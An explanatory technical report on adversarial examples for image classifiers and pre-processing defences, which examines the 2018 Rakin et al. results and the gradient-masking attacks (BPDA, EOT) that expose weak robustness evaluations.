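# Input pre-processing as a defence against adversarial examples: tanh, smoothing, batch normalisation and quantisation, alone and combined

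## What is an adversarial example, and why put a fixed stage in front of the classifier?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small to notice. In the standard example, given in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks the same to the human eye. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that pictures altered to mislead one network tend to mislead others.

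Input pre-processing is one family of defences. The defender passes every picture through a fixed operation, such as a blur or a rounding of the pixel values, before it reaches the classifier. The defender hopes this weakens the effect of the attacker's change while leaving the picture recognisable.

### The definition and the budget

Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let y be its true class. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of small changes, one for each pixel value, and submits x + δ. No pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the l-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change in the list. If the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong, then x + δ is an adversarial example. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*,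 require that the classifier get x right, since an image it already misclassifies needs no attack.

Three image datasets recur in this field. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes, with 3,072 pixel values each. The usual perturbation budget is 0.3 for MNIST and about 8/255, or 0.031, for CIFAR-10. For SVHN, *Blind Pre-Processing* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2018) used 0.047, or 12/255.

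MNIST's budget is roughly ten times CIFAR-10's because nearly all its pixels are either black or white, so a person can still read a digit after large changes. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier can label.

### How an attacker finds one

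Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise L. Both training and the attack use the gradient of L, which gives how fast L would rise or fall as each weight or pixel changes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, needs one gradient calculation and one step:

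x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

If the gradient is 0.02 at one pixel and −0.7 at its neighbour, FGSM raises the first by ε and lowers the second by ε. Every pixel changes by the maximum allowed, whatever the size of its gradient. At ε = 0.25, a kind of network that normally misread about 1% of MNIST digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones.

One big step can overshoot, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and looks again after each:

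1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step. If the attack fails, try another random starting point.

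PGD usually needs only a few steps to fool an ordinary network. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4. The median picture was misclassified after three steps. Since they started from the unchanged picture, three steps cannot have changed any pixel by more than three quarters of ε. On defended networks, some pictures are misclassified only after thousands of steps, so a short run of PGD can make a defence look better than it is.

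Both methods assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights and any pre-processing. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the system's outputs. A common black-box method is to train a substitute network, create adversarial examples against it, and hope that they also fool the original system.

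Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, doubt that the white-box setting is realistic, because an intruder who can read the weights and alter the incoming images might as well alter the prediction. Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attacks anyway, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more.

### Three kinds of accuracy

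Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the classifier gets right. Attacked accuracy is the share it still gets right under the attack that the experimenters ran. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget.

A defence is meant to improve robust accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Almost no experiment can measure this, because checking even one picture means ruling out every permitted perturbation, which Doldo and colleagues describe as computationally intractable in general. Experimenters instead run an attack and count the pictures that are still labelled correctly. If the attack succeeds, the picture is not robust, but if it fails, the picture may be robust or the attack may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. Attacked accuracy is therefore only an upper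 bound on robust accuracy.

Results from Mądry and colleagues illustrate this point. Each column below covers one network they trained to resist PGD, and only the attack changes from row to row.

| White-box attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
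| PGD, longer run with 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have given an accuracy of 56.1%, which is at least about ten points too high. A black-box test would have given an even higher figure. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the network, the original network still classified 64.2% of the pictures correctly.

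Those gaps are modest, and they come from a defence that held up. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used attacks that need no gradients and cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. Gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist, can cause an overestimate of robustness that large.

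### Adversarial training and its price

The networks in the table owe their resistance to adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples made afresh against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst permitted change to an image, and the outer minimum is the defender's choice of weights that minimise the harm from such changes. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images.

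Adversarial training is slow because of the inner problem. Each step of PGD takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training against a K-step attack takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) puts the slowdown in practice at 3 to 30 times. The paper's ordinary CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train, and the version trained against seven-step PGD took 5,418. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.0% to 87.3% but raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from zero to 45.8%.

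Training on FGSM examples reduces the computation needed, since they take only one extra step. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST and cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when large perturbations are allowed, a network trained this way learns to handle FGSM's narrow range of examples and shows no resistance to PGD. Shafahi and colleagues found a better way to save computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the picture, and they matched seven-step training in 785 minutes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that their method still needs over ten hours for CIFAR-10, while ordinary training can finish in minutes.

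Rakin and colleagues objected to adversarial training because the defender does not know which attack to train against and because it doubles the work of training. Given the figures above, the increase is more than double. Rakin and colleagues proposed processing the input instead, and based their reasoning on an older explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave largely linearly. A network consists mostly of weighted sums, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

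Suppose a weighted sum has four inputs, with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and an attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.01. To raise the sum as much as possible, the attacker adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each input with a negative weight. This raises the sum by 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.014. In general, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs whose weights have an average absolute size of m.

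With four inputs, this shift is negligible. With the same average weight of 0.35, it reaches 2.7 for MNIST's 784 inputs and 10.8 for CIFAR-10's 3,072, although no pixel has changed by more than one hundredth. The shift grows this steeply only if the weights do not shrink as the number of inputs grows. Random noise of the same size shifts the result far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

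The linear explanation is exact for a classifier that is a single weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s; its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. The explanation is less secure for deep networks, many of which divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear only within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from a picture towards its FGSM counterpart and found that it crosses many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. The idea that many small changes add up is still a rough guide to why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable, but a defence designed to counter linearity relies on a disputed explanation.

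Rakin and colleagues accepted the diagnosis and drew two remedies from it.

One defence is to add non-linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks of radial basis functions, whose units respond strongly only near particular patterns, had very low confidence when they were fooled. But every deeper model that was non-linear enough to resist perturbation also fitted its training data badly. Rakin and colleagues therefore left the network itself unchanged and put the non-linear function in front of it.

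The other remedy is to discard needless detail in the input. A digital image usually stores each pixel value in 8 bits, so it cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a classifier should not respond to smaller differences either. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) went further, arguing that if a task needs far fewer shades than the format supplies, the extra shades mainly give an attacker more ways to alter the image, and that reducing the number of shades should remove many of those options with little loss of accuracy.

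### A stage in front: f(g(x))

The defended system passes an input x through a pre-processing stage g and then a classifier f, so it computes f(g(x)). The attacker still adds a perturbation δ to x, and the budget still applies to x, but the classifier receives g(x + δ). What matters is how much of the perturbation remains after pre-processing, which is the difference between g(x + δ) and g(x). The stage doesn't change how f computes its weighted sums, but if it halves every pixel's change, it halves the largest shift in the first sum, unless training then doubles the weights to make up for the weaker signal.

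The stages that this report examines are of four kinds:

- A saturating function, such as tanh, acts on each pixel value separately. Its output flattens out for large inputs, so changes there shrink.
- A local smoothing filter replaces each pixel by the mean, median or maximum of its neighbourhood.
- Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. As a pre-processing stage it has no learned parameters and takes both figures from the current batch of images.
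- Quantisation rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Thermometer encoding may follow, which writes the level as a row of ones and then zeros, so that the number of ones gives the level.

Local smoothing differs from randomised smoothing, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and returns the class that the classifier picks most often.

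Engineers like such stages because they are easy to add and don't require generating attacks during training. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), describes reduced colour depth and blurring as simple and light on computation, and both take a few lines of code. The classifier can often stay as it is, or need only retraining on processed images. Thermometer encoding also needs a wider first layer, because it turns each pixel value into a row of digits. Compared with adversarial training, these stages reduce computation only during training, since an adversarially trained network needs no extra computation to make predictions.

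A white-box attacker can attack the fixed stage g and the classifier f as a single function, f(g(x)). Where g is smooth, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that following the gradient through both parts is often enough to get past the defence. Tanh is smooth, but rounding is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Rakin and colleagues' system used both, applying tanh and batch normalisation before a 15-level quantiser.

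## What did the study that combined tanh, smoothing and batch normalisation find?

In *Robust Pre-Processing* (February 2018), Rakin, He and colleagues put tanh, a smoothing filter and batch normalisation in front of an image classifier, and claimed that these stages made adversarial training unnecessary on MNIST. The revised paper, retitled *Blind Pre-Processing*, drops smoothing from the main tables and adds a proposal to hide the stages from the attacker, but most of the remaining figures are the same.

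### The pipeline

A picture passes through five operations in a fixed order.

1. **Tanh.** Each pixel value x becomes (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). On a scale from 0 to 1, black stays at 0, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.46, and white becomes 0.76.
2. **Maximum filter.** A window of 3 by 3 pixels moves across the picture in steps of three, and the largest of the nine values in the window replaces the rest.
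3. **Batch normalisation.** Each value X becomes (X − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation, so the results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. **Quantisation.** Each value moves to one of 15 levels.
5. **Thermometer encoding.** Each level becomes a row of 15 binary digits, so the 784 pixel values of an MNIST picture become 11,760 digits.

The smoothing filter's windows do not overlap, so it keeps only about one value in nine, which leaves a 28 by 28 digit with roughly the detail of a 9 by 9 one.

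The last two operations come from *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018), which proposed them as a defence by themselves. Rakin and colleagues kept both in every variant they tested and varied only the first three. They put those three before the quantiser because they found that this made the system more robust. The quantiser therefore rounds values that batch normalisation has already shifted and stretched, some of them below 0 or above 1. The revised paper gives the number of quantisation levels but not the range they cover.

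### Networks and attacks

The study used a different network for each dataset. One was LeNet, a small, early design for reading digits, and the other two were much deeper ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers.

| Dataset | Network | Budget ε | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.3 | 7 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.047 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.031 | 7 |

The attack was LS-PGA, the version of PGD made for quantised inputs, which Athalye and colleagues call comparatively weak. Rakin and colleagues used the attack settings from the thermometer encoding paper to keep the comparison fair. The attack ran for seven steps, which is short for MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues had used 40 and 100. Rakin and colleagues also note that an attacker needs to run LS-PGA several times because its outcome depends on its random starting point, but the settings they list don't include the number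 of runs.

They trained each variant in two ways: on ordinary pictures only, and with adversarial examples among the training pictures.

### Results for tanh and batch normalisation

The first table gives results, as percentages, for the networks trained without adversarial examples. "No defence" means the plain network, and every row below it includes quantisation and thermometer encoding.

| Without adversarial training | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | SVHN clean | SVHN attacked | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked |
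|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.45 | 0 | 95.1 | 6.99 | 93.72 | 4.10 |
| Thermometer encoding alone | 99.2 | 0 | 96.96 | 48.02 | 90.42 | 43.5 |
| Tanh | 99.56 | 69.55 | 96.56 | 49.39 | 90.36 | 46.14 |
| Batch normalisation | 99.23 | 98.05 | 81.16 | 47.71 | 79.27 | 10.69 |
| Tanh and batch normalisation | 99.2 | 98.3 | 84.19 | 47.86 | 79.67 | 15.45 |

The second table shows the same pre-processing with adversarial training.

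| With adversarial training | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | SVHN clean | SVHN attacked | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 99.03 | 94.02 | 97.18 | 95.02 | 90.18 | 83.6 |
| Tanh | 99.5 | 94.42 | 96.11 | 95.06 | 89.52 | 86.61 |
| Batch normalisation | 99.4 | 98.64 | 45.50 | 93.48 | 53.61 | 75 |
| Tanh and batch normalisation | 99.43 | 98.65 | 59.84 | 94.55 | 63.71 | 77.46 |

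On MNIST, batch normalisation accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy under attack. Without adversarial training, it raises that accuracy from 0 to 98.05%, and adding tanh raises it by another 0.25 percentage points, or 25 of the 10,000 digits. Adversarial training then adds less than one point, with or without tanh. This is the evidence for the claim that MNIST no longer needs adversarial training.

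Tanh alone does much worse on MNIST. Even with adversarial training it reaches 94.42%, below the 95.7% that Rakin and colleagues list for a network trained on PGD examples without pre-processing.

Batch normalisation has the opposite effect on photographs. On SVHN without adversarial training, it lowers clean accuracy by almost 16 points compared with thermometer encoding alone and does not improve attacked accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and attacked accuracy from 43.5% to 10.69%, about chance level for ten classes.

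The adversarially trained networks with batch normalisation classify attacked photographs more accurately than clean ones, by 48 points on SVHN. Those attacked figures cannot be robust accuracy, which can never exceed clean accuracy because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged.

Rakin and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation lowers clean accuracy too much on SVHN and CIFAR-10, so they kept only tanh for those datasets. The stages in their recommended defence therefore depend on the dataset. They chose each set of stages by comparing the same results that they report, which tends to overstate how well the chosen set performs.

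### What tanh adds to thermometer encoding

The fair baseline for tanh or any other added stage is thermometer encoding alone, because the tanh system also contains that encoding. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, accuracy under attack is 4.10% for the undefended network, 43.5% with thermometer encoding alone and 46.14% for the tanh system. Comparing the tanh system with the undefended network therefore overstates the effect of tanh.

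| Dataset | Training | Tanh's gain in attacked accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | +69.55 points | +0.36 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | +0.40 | +0.47 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | +1.37 | −0.40 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | +0.04 | −1.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | +2.64 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | +3.01 | −0.66 |

Only one of the six gains is large, and it is on the easiest dataset, without adversarial training. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, tanh adds between 0.04 and about 3 percentage points. The smallest gain is about ten of SVHN's 26,032 test images, while the same network misclassifies nearly 280 more clean images than the baseline.

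The gains on CIFAR-10 are harder to dismiss, because they are similar with and without adversarial training and clean accuracy drops only slightly. However, the tables give a single figure for each system and don't show how much it would vary between training runs, so a difference of three points may or may not be due to tanh.

On both photograph datasets, adversarial training improves accuracy under attack far more than tanh does. With thermometer encoding alone, it adds 47 points on SVHN and 40 on CIFAR-10. Rakin and colleagues claim to have removed the need for adversarial training only on MNIST.

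Rakin and colleagues also report a higher CIFAR-10 baseline with adversarial training, 83.6% against Buckman and colleagues' original 79.16%, and attribute the difference to their deeper network. Comparing their 86.61% with the original 79.16% would therefore mix the effect of tanh with the effect of a different network.

### The smoothing results

The first version of the paper includes the results for the maximum filter. On MNIST without adversarial training, tanh alone reached 69.55%, but smoothing with the filter after tanh reduced this to 0. Adding batch normalisation to these two stages raised the result to 98.36%, only 0.06 points more than tanh and batch normalisation without the filter.

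Adversarial training repaired some of the damage.

| MNIST, with adversarial training | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tanh | 94.42% |
| Tanh and filter | 83.54% |
| Tanh and batch normalisation | 98.65% |
| Filter and batch normalisation | 98.63% |
| All three | 98.61% |

Adding the smoothing filter to tanh lowers accuracy by about 11 points. With batch normalisation, adding or removing either of the other stages changes the result by at most four digits in 10,000. Rakin and colleagues concluded that smoothing helps only when there is no adversarial training, and that both tanh and smoothing fail without batch normalisation. The second conclusion fits the MNIST results better than the first. The only sign that smoothing helps alongside tanh and batch normalisation is a gain of 0.06 points, or six digits in 10,000.

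Smoothing did more harm on photographs. Rakin and colleagues report that it lowered clean accuracy on SVHN to 69.12%, and that combining it with batch normalisation gave the worst results on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. They suggest the network was not learning properly.

One of the SVHN figures supports this. Systems that combine smoothing with batch normalisation score 18.92%, about what a network would get by answering "1" for every picture. According to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), the digit 1 makes up about 19% of SVHN's training pictures and 20% of its test pictures. An attack cannot lower the accuracy of a network that ignores its input, so we cannot tell from such a figure whether smoothing weakens the effect of a perturbation.

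### Sigmoid, filter type, order and batch size

Rakin and colleagues also compared alternatives for individual stages on MNIST. The largest difference was between tanh and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), another S-shaped curve common in neural networks. Sigmoid scored 0% without adversarial training and 8% with it, while tanh scored 69.55% and 94.42%.

This result is odd, because sigmoid is a tanh curve stretched sideways, halved in height and moved up. Sigmoid also did far worse than thermometer encoding with no function, which reached 94.02% with adversarial training. A lack of non-linearity cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

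Sigmoid's narrow output range may explain the collapse to 8%. Sigmoid maps pixel values between 0 and 1 to values between 0.50 and 0.73, so black and white end up only 0.23 apart. If LS-PGA changed sigmoid's outputs by up to 0.3, it could turn any black pixel white. If it changed the original pixels instead, sigmoid would have shrunk the perturbation along with the range of pixel values, and a collapse to 8% would be surprising. Rakin and colleagues describe ε as the limit on changes to the input pixels, but do not make clear whether they mean before or after pre-processing. Even if the attack did act on the processed values, that would not explain tanh's gain over thermometer encoding, because tanh narrows the range too.

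The study compared average and maximum filters for smoothing, found the maximum filter better, and used it in all further experiments. It also found that tanh works better before batch normalisation than after it, but gives no figures for either comparison.

Batch size matters because batch normalisation takes its mean and standard deviation from the whole batch. With a batch of one, it simply normalises each picture separately. Rakin and colleagues plotted accuracy on MNIST against batch size:

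- With adversarial training, accuracy generally rose as the batch grew.
- Without adversarial training, accuracy was highest at a batch size of 50.

The researchers chose a batch size of 100, at which the system with adversarial training did slightly better than at 50 and the system without it did slightly worse. Batch size is therefore a setting of the defence, and the classifier's answer for one picture can depend on the other pictures in its batch.

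### Larger budgets and other attacks

Rakin and colleagues next varied the maximum perturbation size, ε, on MNIST. Their figures at ε = 0.3 match those for the system with all three stages, although the revised paper describes the method as tanh and batch normalisation.

| Attacked accuracy on MNIST | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing, ordinary training | 98.99% | 98.68% | 98.36% | 97.78% | 95.52% |
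| Pre-processing, adversarial training | 99.07% | 98.88% | 98.61% | 98.22% | 97.88% |
| Thermometer encoding alone, adversarial training | 98.52% | 96.85% | 94.02% | 82.64% | 38.08% |

The study presents the slow decline in accuracy as proof of a "universal robust defense". But the figures at ε = 0.5 cannot be robust accuracy. Perturbations of that size can turn every digit uniform grey, so no classifier could score more than about 11%, the share of the most common digit. Even thermometer encoding's 38.08% is above that limit, so LS-PGA missed perturbations that would have fooled all three systems.

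The paper's closing discussion covers other attacks in less detail. Without adversarial training, the defence was close to 96% accurate under FGSM. If that figure is for MNIST, a single step of FGSM caused more errors than seven steps of LS-PGA, which left at least 98.3% of the digits correctly classified. Rakin and colleagues also tested an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. They report that it needed larger changes against their system than against other defences, on all three distance measures they used.

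The two versions of the paper differ on the attack by Athalye and colleagues, which had just broken thermometer encoding. In the first, Rakin and colleagues were still testing their defence against it. In the second, they report a "reasonable amount of success", without figures, and argue that the attack fails if the pre-processing is hidden.

### Why Rakin and colleagues thought it worked

The study started from the linearity argument and so looked for non-linear functions to put in front of the network. Batch normalisation does not fit that plan, since the study itself describes it as a linear layer, yet it gave the best results on MNIST.

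Their second explanation uses histograms of pixel values. In the first version, the standard deviation of MNIST's pixel values rises from 78 before pre-processing to 252 after it. Rakin and colleagues reasoned that more widely spread values make the edges of a digit stand out more, so added noise matters less.

Batch normalisation increases the standard deviation to 1 on the scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, or 255 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It does this by multiplying every difference between pixels by the same factor, here about 3.2. If the attacker has already altered the picture, the perturbation grows by the same factor as the edges, and the network gains nothing. The increase can therefore explain greater robustness only if the attacker's budget applies after the multiplication. A change of 0.3 to the normalised values would correspond to a change of only about 0.09 in the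 original pixels.

In the revised version, they apply the same reasoning to CIFAR-10. They report that tanh increases the spread of the pixel values, whereas batch normalisation hardly changes the distribution, and they give this as one reason why batch normalisation fails there. Both parts of this argument are doubtful. The slope of tanh is never greater than 1, so tanh can only bring pixel values closer together, which lowers their standard deviation unless something rescales them afterwards. Batch normalisation shifts and stretches the values, which leaves the shape of the histogram unchanged on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The histograms therefore do not explain why batch normalisation succeeds on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10.

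Rakin and colleagues also proposed a single score for comparing defences, which they called α. If x is clean accuracy and y is attacked accuracy, then

α = y/(x + y) × 100%

On MNIST with adversarial training, α is 49.8% for tanh with batch normalisation and 45.98% for tanh with the filter, the same order as their attacked accuracies. Rakin and colleagues state that higher accuracy also goes with higher α on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but their results contradict this. On SVHN with adversarial training, α works out at 67.3% for batch normalisation and 49.7% for tanh, although tanh has higher clean and attacked accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the values are 58.3% and 49.2%, again higher for the system they rejected. Low clean accuracy raises α. A classifier that gave every picture the same answer would have equal clean and attacked accuracy, and so an α of 50%, slightly better than the best MNIST system in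 their comparison.

### Where the figures disagree

Several results appear with different values in different places.

| Result | Values given | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best MNIST result, ordinary training | 98.29, 98.3, 98.36 | The first two are tanh with batch normalisation, before and after rounding; the third is all three stages |
| Best MNIST result, adversarial training | 98.65, 98.66, 98.7 | Rounding or a slip |
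| Thermometer encoding on MNIST, adversarial training | 94.02, 94.3 | The second matches the figure that Buckman and colleagues published |
| Tanh and filter on MNIST, adversarial training | 83.54, 84.54 | A misprint; the α of 45.98% fits the lower value |
| Tanh on CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 86.61, 86.66 | A slip |
| Undefended SVHN network, clean accuracy | 97.9, 95.1 | Unexplained change between versions |

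Most of these differences are too small to alter a conclusion, but the last one changes whether the defence appears to reduce clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, the SVHN network with tanh has a clean accuracy of 96.56%, which is 1.3 points below the first version's baseline but 1.5 points above the revised one.

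## Do the reported figures measure robustness?

The main results of Rakin and colleagues come from LS-PGA, which avoids the quantiser's zero gradient by working on a smoothed version of the quantised input. The smoothing may point the attack in unhelpful directions, so it can miss perturbations that would have fooled the network.

### Gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design made gradients useless to an attacker. Gradient masking can also occur without such a design, when a network happens to learn weights whose gradients point the wrong way.

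Obfuscated gradients take three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding produces them because its output stays constant between one jump and the next. Numerical errors can produce them too.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness. If a defence resizes every picture by a random amount, the gradient for one size is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations, such as a defence that passes a picture through a network many times in a row. The gradient of the whole chain is the product of the gradients of its links, so ten links with a slope of 0.1 each leave a slope of one ten-billionth.

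In all three cases, small changes to the picture can still change the classifier's answer. The attacker only needs another way to find them.

### BPDA: the real stage forwards, a smooth one backwards

Athalye and colleagues designed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with shattered gradients. A gradient calculation has a forward pass, which turns the picture into a prediction and a loss, and a backward pass, which works out how the loss depends on each pixel. BPDA keeps the real pre-processing stage g on the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, smooth function on the backward pass.

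Many stages barely change the picture, so g(x) is close to x. The simplest stand-in is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The attacker computes g(x), takes the gradient of the classifier's loss at that point, and applies it to x as though g were not there:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = g(x)

Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth and one pixel has the value 0.62. The classifier receives 0.6, and a slightly larger pixel value would make no difference, so the true gradient is zero and plain PGD does not change the pixel. With BPDA, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at 0.6. If it is positive, the attacker raises the pixel to 0.63, then to 0.64, and so on. At 0.66 the pixel rounds to 0.7, and the classifier's input changes.

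Each of these steps is only approximately right, so BPDA often needs more of them than PGD does on an undefended network. It also has to use the real stage on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence.

Against a randomised defence, the attacker needs a different method, expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can search over a different set of variables or use BPDA to avoid differentiating through the long calculation.

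Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partially. One of the six was a set of five image transformations for ImageNet, the strongest of which had kept accuracy above 60% in its designers' tests. BPDA with the identity function was enough to break bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Breaking random cropping and rescaling required EOT, and breaking the remaining two transformations required both methods. The attack on the strongest transformation reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation its designers had considered.

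### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of gradient masking. The 2018 study clearly shows two of them and probably a third.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Results of Rakin and colleagues on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step | Accuracy was close to 96% under FGSM and at least 98.3% under LS-PGA, if the FGSM figure is for MNIST |
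| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | They report good results against black-box attacks but give no figures |
| Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't always succeed | With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture | At ε = 0.5, which is enough to erase any digit, the networks misread only 4.5% and 2.1% of the digits |
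| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Following a useful gradient should beat guessing | They report no such test |
| A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful | A larger budget gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from | Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with ordinary training and 1.2 with adversarial training |

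Another weakness is the small number of attack steps. Rakin and colleagues used seven on MNIST, while Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps and argue that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand makes no sense.

Any of the five warning signs is good evidence that an attack is too weak, but the absence of all five doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a defence that passes this test and still relies on gradient masking.

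Popovic and colleagues' example was Parametric Noise Injection, which Rakin, He and Fan proposed in 2019 after co-writing the 2018 study with a fourth researcher. It adds random noise inside the network and adjusts the amount during training. Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training and ε = 4/255. One version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than for the same network without the noise. They recommend adding this averaging (EOT) to the checklist but warn that even this may not catch every case.

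### Check one: leaving the picture unchanged

Two checks that don't require running an attack can reveal that a reported accuracy isn't robust accuracy. The first is whether the reported figure exceeds clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave a picture unchanged.

Four of the systems that Rakin and colleagues trained with adversarial examples exceed this limit. The last column below gives the minimum number of test images that each network must have misclassified before the attack but classified correctly after it, assuming that Rakin and colleagues used the full test sets.

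| System with adversarial training | Clean | Attacked | Pictures that LS-PGA corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, batch normalisation | 45.50% | 93.48% | 12,490 of 26,032 |
| SVHN, tanh and batch normalisation | 59.84% | 94.55% | 9,036 of 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation | 53.61% | 75% | 2,139 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh and batch normalisation | 63.71% | 77.46% | 1,375 of 10,000 |

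On SVHN with batch normalisation, the attack corrected the network's answer for nearly half of the pictures. This may be because the network had trained on LS-PGA examples and learned to rely on the pattern that LS-PGA leaves in a picture.

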